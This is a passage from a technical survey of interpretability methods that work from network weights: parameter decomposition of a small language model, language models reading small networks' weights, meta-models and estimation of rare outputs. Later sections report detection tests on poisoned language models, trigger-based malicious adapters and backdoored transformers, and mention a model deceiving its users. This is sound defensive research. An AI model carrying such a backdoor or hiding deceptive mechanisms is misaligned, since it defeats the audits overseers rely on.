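where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on, and the output should be the same wherever it ends up. A penalty on *g* pushes the helper to mark as few subcomponents as possible as important, so nobody has to guess the number.

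This version solved all of APD's toy problems and two harder ones. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted it to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model with an induction head. In GPT-2 Small, they found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball", but did not decompose the whole model.

### Decomposing a whole language model

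*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a version that does decompose a whole language model. This version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), differs mainly by replacing some of the random strengths with deliberately bad ones.

Suppose two subcomponents cancel each other, one adding 5 to a score and the other subtracting 5. Switching both off leaves the score unchanged, so that test would miss their effects. Setting their strengths at random changes the score by about 1.7 on average, and the worst choice, switching off only one, changes it by 5. During training, VPD uses gradients to search for the strengths that change the output most. When the researchers left this search out, they could find strengths for the supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the output a worse match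 for the original than random guessing would be.

A second change discourages subcomponents with several unrelated uses, because even a rank-one matrix can combine two mechanisms. If a subcomponent matters on *s* tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to *s* log₂(1 + *s*). This formula gives about 4,600 for one subcomponent that matters on 512 tokens, but a total of about 4,100 for two that matter on 256 tokens each, so splitting the subcomponent lowers the penalty.

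The model has four layers and 67 million weights. The researchers decomposed the 28 million weights in its 24 attention and hidden-neuron matrices, and left out the table that represents tokens. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents. Each consists of two directions, so together they take up about 121 million numbers. The same number of full-size APD parts would have taken up 1.1 trillion.

Training left 9,972 subcomponents in use, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that an average of 205, or 2.1 per cent, matter at each token. Halving the number of subcomponents available, or increasing it up to fourfold, hardly changed the number in use. In transcoders, by contrast, features kept splitting as the dictionaries grew.

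To test the decomposition, the researchers compared the model's prediction error with different subcomponents switched on. They also worked out how much of the original training it would take to reach the same error:

| Subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
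| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last figure looks poor partly because language models improve most early in training, and the final small improvements take most of the computation.

Strengths chosen deliberately to disrupt the predictions did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such strengths, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. At 40.2, the altered model gave almost no probability to tokens that the original model had given high probability. The subcomponents labelled unimportant can therefore still change the output drastically in certain combinations.

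The researchers want more robustness than this, but argue that complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 10,000 idle subcomponents each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Together they typically change a score by about 1, but removing only the negative ones would change it by about 50. Real uses of the decomposition are unlikely to involve such a finely tuned choice. To limit such tuning, the researchers' test uses the same strengths for every text in a batch. They have no principled way to decide how many search steps a good decomposition should withstand.

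### How the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model expects "her" with a probability of 58.6 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced two routes to this prediction:

1. Subcomponents in the first layer respond to "princess", among other words associated with women. Attention in the last layer carries this information forward to "lost" and raises the score of "her". When the researchers removed the subcomponent that writes it there, the model's first choice became "his".
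2. Other subcomponents respond to "lost" as a verb. Through the hidden neurons of the third layer, they raise the score of pronouns that can follow a verb.

Six subcomponents are enough for both routes, but a search that also had to withstand deliberately bad strengths kept 150. The researchers compared the two sets by the probability of "her":

| Subcomponents kept | All others off | All others at the worst strengths found |
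|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89.5% | below 0.05% |
| 150 | 100.0% | 44.3% |

When everything else is off, the six do better than the full model because the full model also contains routes to other words. The six include nothing to suppress those routes. In a forum post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that this casts doubt on circuits found by most other search methods. But the six passed a milder test, in which "her" still had a probability of 96.9 per cent with the other subcomponents at random strengths. How incomplete the small circuit looks therefore depends on how strict the test is. The researchers did not try to understand all 150.

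For "The prince lost", the larger set had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the set for the "princess" sentence. The six main subcomponents for "his" were less specific to gender. When the researchers ran the "princess" sentence with only these six, the model predicted "his", so it may treat "his" as the default.

VPD can also describe attention that several heads carry out together. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent make most of the heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. A circuit that lists whole heads, like the one for "John and Mary", would split this single mechanism into several parts.

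### How many of the weights matter

Researchers call a network degenerate if its weights can change in some directions without affecting its behaviour. The number of weights then overstates how much there is to explain. Suppose a small change δ in the N weights changes the outputs by Jδ, where the matrix J contains the slope of every output with respect to every weight. The free directions are those for which Jδ = 0, and what remains is the effective number of parameters:

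$$N_{\text{eff}}=N-(\text{number of independent free directions})=\operatorname{rank}J$$

The two-neuron network that outputs the larger of two numbers has six weights. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged. This gives each neuron one free direction, so the effective number of weights is four. If x₁ were always well above x₂, and x₂ well above zero, both neurons would always be active. The output would then be a fixed multiple of x₁ plus a fixed multiple of x₂, and the effective number would fall to two. The two additional free directions would no longer be free once other inputs occurred.

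A matrix can also be redundant because it is close to a low-rank matrix. The output map of the modular-addition network is almost exactly rank 10, so it needs only 10 × (113 + 512 − 10) = 6,150 free numbers instead of 57,856.

In Goodfire's model, the 205 subcomponents that matter on an average token contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3 per cent of the weights that VPD decomposed. But different tokens need different subcomponents, and all 9,972 together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to. The original matrices contain 28 million. The description is therefore short for any one input, but the full description is about as long as the weights themselves. Lillicrap and Kording would expect this of a network that has learned many unrelated facts.

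Degeneracy may also prevent researchers from finding a single correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD several times from random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions. A perfect match would score 1, and untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13. Transcoders trained in the usual way matched more closely across runs, at 0.61 to 0.81. The researchers suspect that many decompositions may be equally faithful, just as the XOR network had many explanations. Having many good solutions may also be part of the reason networks learn well.

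### Weights or activations

Sparse autoencoders start from activations, which are much smaller than weights and easier to connect with meanings. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* compares activations to a model's thoughts and argues that reading them does not immediately explain the computations behind them.

One reason is that activations contain patterns the network never uses. Suppose ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². The next layer uses only the combination of their activations that gives x², but the activations also vary in other directions. You need the outgoing weights to tell which combination matters, because the activations alone don't show it.

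A sparse description can also combine things that the network treats separately. Suppose a network represents blue and red squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape independently. Training a sparse autoencoder favours four features such as "blue square", because then only one is active at a time. The features "blue", "red", "square" and "circle" match the network's computation better, but two of them are active for every object. With ten colours and ten shapes, the autoencoder would learn 100 combined features, although 20 separate ones would be enough.

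Starting from weights has its own serious limitation, because weights alone don't show what the inputs mean. A network that always picks the larger of two numbers is harmless if the numbers are film ratings but dangerous if they are drug doses. The weights are the same in both cases, so analysing them alone cannot show whether the network is safe. Analysing a network's internals, whether weights or activations, may also fail to reveal what the network never learned, such as a warning sign it should recognise.

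This objection is correct, but parameter decomposition uses data as well as weights. VPD runs the model on text to determine which subcomponents matter, and a language model labels them by reading passages where they matter. If the text leaves out a kind of input, the decomposition may miss the mechanisms that handle it. Both approaches need data to interpret the result, so the real difference between them is what they split up.

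A weight matrix has many possible decompositions. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to narrow the choice. Their method learns features and weight parts together. Each part switches on only when its feature is active, so the feature gives some indication of what the part reads or writes.

### Obstacles to decomposing larger models

VPD's developers write in their forum post that the approach is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but so far they have applied it only to small models. A model with 8 billion weights has about 280 times as many weights as VPD decomposed, and nobody knows how the number of subcomponents would grow with model size.

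The helper network accounts for a large part of the computing resources the method needs. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain. By a rough count, training it took about twice as much computation as training the original language model, not counting the search for bad strengths. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger helpers, and deeper models may need more steps of that search. The strength of each penalty and the learning rates also need tuning. Researchers can check the result against known mechanisms in a toy network, but not in a language model, whose mechanisms are not known beforehand.

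Cao and colleagues tested VPD on single weight matrices in larger models. They showed a language model four passages where a given part was active and one where a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For a matrix in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it picked correctly 20 per cent of the time with VPD's parts, which is no better than guessing, and 62 per cent of the time with parts from Cao and colleagues' own method. They also applied their method to a matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They attribute the difference in scores partly to training each matrix's parts to reproduce that matrix's own output, while VPD relies on the model's final output, many layers later. VPD is hard to tune, so its developers might have got better results with it. Unlike VPD, the new method does not require the parts to add up to the original weights, and Cao and colleagues have not decomposed a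 whole model.

Another option is to explain only part of what a model does. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, choose a set of inputs and leave everything the model does not need for them in one large, unexplained remainder. For code in CSS, the language that describes how web pages look, they needed 1,638 subcomponents of Goodfire's model and about 7 per cent of the computation required for the full decomposition. With only these subcomponents, the model's predictions stayed fairly close to the original for CSS and collapsed for other languages.

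They also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its token table, about the size of GPT-2 Small. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents behind these two completions and swapped the writing directions of two pairs. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its other predictions hardly changed. This is good evidence that the subcomponents do what the researchers thought, because they were not trained to be swapped. But short memorised phrases are an easy case. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that the method can miss redundant mechanisms, such as GPT-2 Small's backup name movers, if other mechanisms are enough to produce the output.

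A reader who replied to the forum post doubted that VPD suits the mechanisms that matter most for safety. VPD favours subcomponents that matter on few tokens, but a model that deceives its users might use the mechanisms behind the deception almost constantly. VPD can in principle find such mechanisms, since the query subcomponent that attends to recent tokens matters on 96.7 per cent of tokens. But VPD's penalties discourage such subcomponents, and nobody has tested whether it would keep a complicated one in a single piece.

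Even a perfect set of subcomponents would not fully explain the model. The graph for "her" shows how strongly subcomponents influence one another on one sentence, but nobody can use it to calculate the model's output without running the model. To do that, researchers would also need to describe how subcomponents interact when several feed the same neuron, because the neuron's activation function does not simply add up their effects. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study these interactions, but their first results suggest that the interactions are simpler than they could have been.

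## Predicting behaviour from weights without running the model

Circuits, features and subcomponents are meant for people to read. A machine could instead go directly from a network's weights to a statement about what the network does. Researchers have tried this by giving the weights to a language model, by training a network on thousands of other networks, and by calculating how the weights transform a whole range of inputs at once.

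### A language model reads an image classifier

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights as plain text and name the game the network had learned to play. They used the term *weight-space programming* for this skill, along with repairing networks and writing them from scratch. Ahmed (2026) asked in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* whether such answers come from the weights or from familiarity with well-known datasets.

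Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights on five datasets and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text, rounded to three decimals. Claude had no tools, could not run the network and was not told the names of the dataset or its classes.

For two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Claude named the dataset with 90 and 92 per cent confidence. It had evidence for this in the last layer, where several hidden neurons have weights of one sign to the four vehicle outputs (0, 1, 8 and 9) and of the opposite sign to the six animal outputs.

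Ahmed then renumbered one classifier's outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group in its new place but still assumed the usual order, so it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, for example mistaking automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. Claude could tell from the weights which outputs belong together but supplied their names from memory. When Ahmed scrambled the values within each block of weights, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though with only 45 per cent confidence.

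Claude did worse on less famous data. It identified the training data of all three fast-food classifiers as CIFAR-10, and mistook Japanese characters for the handwritten digits of MNIST. It also concluded that a satellite-image classifier with 99.57 per cent accuracy sorted photographs of animals. One feature in this network responds most to trees and increases the output for trees. Claude reasonably interpreted the feature as "dark green", but wrongly took the output to be "frog".

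Claude was much better at working out how a network had been trained. For one network trained for three updates, Claude inferred that there had been about three. The number can be estimated from the network's normalisation layers, each of which stores a running average of how much its inputs vary. This average starts at 1 and by default keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each update, so for an input that hardly varies it falls to about 0.9³ = 0.729 after three updates.

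Ahmed ran most conditions only once and never asked Claude to calculate the output for a particular input. The study therefore shows where Claude's answers came from in these cases, but not whether Claude could follow a computation through the middle layers.

### Where things are and what they do

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the MIT experiment at the Alan Turing Institute (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, and both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But these networks receive the game as a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt identifies which inputs represent the player, the obstacles and so on. Inputs that are never active during training keep their small initial weights, so a person can also see the layout in a simple heat map of the first layer.

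Goworek and colleagues trained networks on new games to test whether Astra reads more than the layout. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them. An earlier network, trained for less time, used only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six. Astra was clearly reading the weights, but it learned where things are and mostly missed how the game works.

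In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) set the grading rules before each experiment and used networks that take no grid as input. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. It named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts by finding which bytes of the console's memory had the largest weights and, for some games, recalling what those bytes store. For four simpler control tasks, Kundu gave every network the same numbers of inputs and outputs so that these would not reveal the task. The numbers happened to match those of a task called LunarLander, which Claude named in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu changed the numbers, Claude named another task that matched the new ones in 21 of 28 attempts.

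The three studies cover a wide range of sizes:

| Network | Weights | Question | Correct | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks | about 1,500 | Which task? | 13 of 40 | Kundu |
| Atari games | 13,586 | Which game? | 14 of 20 | Kundu |
| Games on a grid | about 17,000 | Which game? | 12 of 12 | Goworek and colleagues |
| Image classifiers | about 125,000 | Which dataset? | 3 of 9 | Ahmed |
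| Character-level language models | 7.1 million | Which language? | 5 of 15 | Kundu |
| Language models, one of them poisoned | 190 million | Which of the two? | 10 of 10 or 7 of 10 | Goworek and colleagues |

(Claude could analyse the character-level models with Python. The other rows involve no code.)

Accuracy does not fall steadily with size, but the table is a poor test of how size affects accuracy because the questions differ so much. Random guessing would get half the answers right in the last row, and the score of 5 out of 15 came from answering "English" every time. Nobody has yet asked the same question about networks that differ only in size.

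Larger networks do take more tokens to read. Kundu measured 2.6 to 4.6 tokens per weight, depending on the format, so GPT-2 Small would take at least 330 million tokens. The two language models in the last row would take about a billion. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that Goworek and colleagues also tried, used about 10 million input tokens in its longest attempts, so it can have read only about 1 per cent of the weights.

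### The right verdict for the wrong reason

The poisoned models had learned to write gibberish after a particular trigger word. Astra always identified the model poisoned throughout training, because training had changed the weights for a few very rare tokens in that model but not in the other. It mistook these tokens for the trigger, when they were probably left over from the gibberish. When a model was poisoned only at the end of training, Astra identified it 7 times out of 10. Random guessing would do at least that well 17 per cent of the time. Astra usually concluded, again wrongly, that this model had learned to stop writing early.

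Goworek and colleagues also tested *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. When one adapter in a pair was malicious and the other only changed the model's tone, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. It did no better than chance when the malicious adapter acted only after a trigger word. It did not find a trigger or describe the harmful behaviour in any of these tests. An auditor would know which model to distrust, but not what to look for or which inputs to block.

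### When the weights contain the answer

Language models do far better when the weights fully determine the answer. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 1,461 problems about small networks. Astra could analyse the weights with programs it wrote and run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything. It solved all 448 problems whose answers follow from the weights and the task description alone, and 514 of the 742 whose answers depend on real data it had not seen.

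One of the solved problems comes close to what Olah hoped reading weights could achieve. A network of about 20 neurons contains six counters, and the task is to find how many steps each output takes to repeat. If an output depends on two counters, one repeating every 7 steps and the other every 9, it repeats every 63. With six counters the answer can exceed 10¹³ steps, but a single run covers only 1,024. Astra read the counters from the weights and calculated the exact answer in all 20 cases without running the network.

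The researchers had written those weights with a program. Trained networks are harder to read. Goworek and colleagues found a similar contrast with a network that Astra had written for the game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two language models each translated the network into Python code without running it, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

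By contrast, Astra could rarely tell which output of a trained classifier stood for which breed of dog or cat. It solved 2 of 12 problems when given at most three of the 12 breed names. These networks are small, so size was not the obstacle. As with the film ratings and drug doses, the weights do not fully reveal what the inputs and outputs mean.

Some of this difficulty may be specific to one generation of models. Astra solved 13 of 30 problems chosen from those where it did worst, and its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 29.

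### Networks trained on other networks

A *meta-model* learns from examples, whereas a language model brings outside knowledge to the weights. Each example is a whole network labelled with a property such as its accuracy or how it was trained. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites an early success from 2020, in which Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of small networks from summary statistics of their weights, with an R² of at least 0.98 and without running the networks on any data.

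Predicting what a network has learned to recognise is harder. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) took an existing image classifier, reset its last 400,000 weights and retrained them to pick out one of 1,000 classes. He did this 60,000 times, then trained a meta-model to predict the class from the retrained weights. The correct class was among the meta-model's top ten predictions 47 per cent of the time.

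The meta-model had about 400 million weights, a thousand times as many as it received as input. Most of them were probably needed just to take in that input, since a linear map from 400,000 numbers to 1,024 has 410 million weights. The same map for GPT-2 Small would have 127 billion weights.

Reordering symmetry makes the problem harder, because the meta-model has to give the same answer for every ordering of the hidden neurons. One solution is for the meta-model to apply the same function *f* to each neuron's weights and add up the results. The order then cannot matter, because *f*(A) + *f*(B) = *f*(B) + *f*(A). *Interfaces and Modules* lists several designs that extend this idea to networks with many layers. Atkinson instead let the meta-model learn the symmetry from examples. He added as many as 400 reordered copies of each network to the training data, and the share of correct answers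 among the ten best guesses rose from 47 to 86.2 per cent.

The meta-model relied partly on traces that training leaves in the weights, so this does not mean that it had learned to work out behaviour. Atkinson also shuffled neurons without moving their weights with them, which scrambles what a network does but leaves many statistics of its weights intact. With one layer shuffled, the meta-model still named the original class far more often than chance, although the network should no longer have recognised it. For networks trained to recognise two classes, the meta-model put both among its ten best guesses only 8.1 per cent of the time.

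The need for so many examples may be the biggest obstacle for large models, because each example a meta-model learns from is an entire trained network. In another of Atkinson's experiments, the task was just to tell apart two kinds of network with 5,000 weights each, and the meta-model needed more than 100,000 of these networks to do it well. Training that many large language models for this purpose would be impractical.

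Adapters are more practical to study because people can make many of them for one base model. The usual kind, LoRA, adds a low-rank matrix to an existing weight matrix, and the low-rank matrix takes far fewer numbers to describe. *W2T* (2026) reports using only these weights to predict how well a language model's adapter would do on school science questions, and to recover attributes of the data used to train adapters on faces and birds. Because an adapter leaves out most of the model, these results don't show how the base model works.

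### Training a language model to read weights

Kabra and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a language model with 3 billion weights to read transformers with about 2,000. They first tried to have it simulate the small transformers. When it had to compute a whole layer of hidden neurons in one step, its accuracy stalled at 45 per cent, which it could reach by ignoring that layer's weights. It reached 99 per cent on new transformers when it only had to multiply by one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the rest. But this amounts to running the small transformer, with far more computation than running it directly.

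They then trained a second version to answer questions about harmless defects, such as neurons that never activate, and tested whether it could detect hidden backdoors. Given one backdoored and one clean transformer, it rated the backdoored one as more suspicious 93 per cent of the time for the standard kind of backdoor, and 81 per cent of the time for a mixture of four kinds. Within the mixture, the better of two simple statistical tests narrowly beat the language model on the standard kind (93 per cent against 89), but did worse than the model on the other three, and little or no better than chance on two of those. When they started training from the version that could simulate transformers, the 81 per cent fell to 73, so the ability to calculate what a network does was little help in judging whether it was suspicious.

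At one setting, the reader caught 94 per cent of the standard backdoors and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean transformers. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 5 per cent of the flagged models would have one. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in all the weights will take too much computation for models with more than a few million weights. They have not tested whether compressed weights would still show the signs of a backdoor.

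### Calculating an average instead of sampling it

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wants to calculate properties of a network's behaviour from its weights. Running the network on random inputs and averaging the results can also estimate these properties, so the calculation is only worthwhile if it is more accurate than this sampling for the same amount of computing.

One neuron shows how it can be. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂). The sum inside is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. For a normal variable Z with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU is

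$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(Z)]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995. Sampling would take about 85,000 runs to get within roughly 0.01 of this.

With more layers the calculation is only approximate, because neurons that share inputs vary together and their outputs after ReLU are no longer normal. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer. The summary contains their averages, how they vary together and, in more accurate versions, further numbers called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution is from normal. The approximation is better in wider networks because the next layer adds up more activations, and sums with more terms are closer to normal.

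The researchers tested this on networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, their best methods had a mean squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of arithmetic. The advantage shrank with depth. It was 10 to 100 times with four hidden layers, and with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers also proved, for polynomial activation functions rather than ReLU, that the advantage grows in proportion to the width when the depth is fixed and the target error is small enough. In practice, the calculations often take longer than sampling because the researchers have not optimised the code.

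The advantage is greatest for rare outputs. In one test, the researchers estimated how often an output exceeds 3, using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. That many samples would miss an event with a probability of 1 in 570,000 about 99 per cent of the time. The calculation was typically off by less than 30 per cent.

Random networks have not learned anything, however. Training makes weights work together in particular ways, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that some departures from a normal distribution may then matter, even though the method can ignore them in a random network. The researchers hope to record which ones matter during training. They also need a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for realistic text.

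Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows the record to be as long as the network and just as hard for people to read, provided an algorithm can use it. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million probability. An algorithm given this information can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, while direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

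Such an estimate has a weaker guarantee than the compact proofs for the networks that find the largest of four numbers. Those proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy for one particular network, while Wu and colleagues prove that the error of their estimates is small on average over random weights. An accurate estimate of a rare failure's probability also does not identify the inputs that cause it, and the probability may be very different for users whose inputs follow another distribution.
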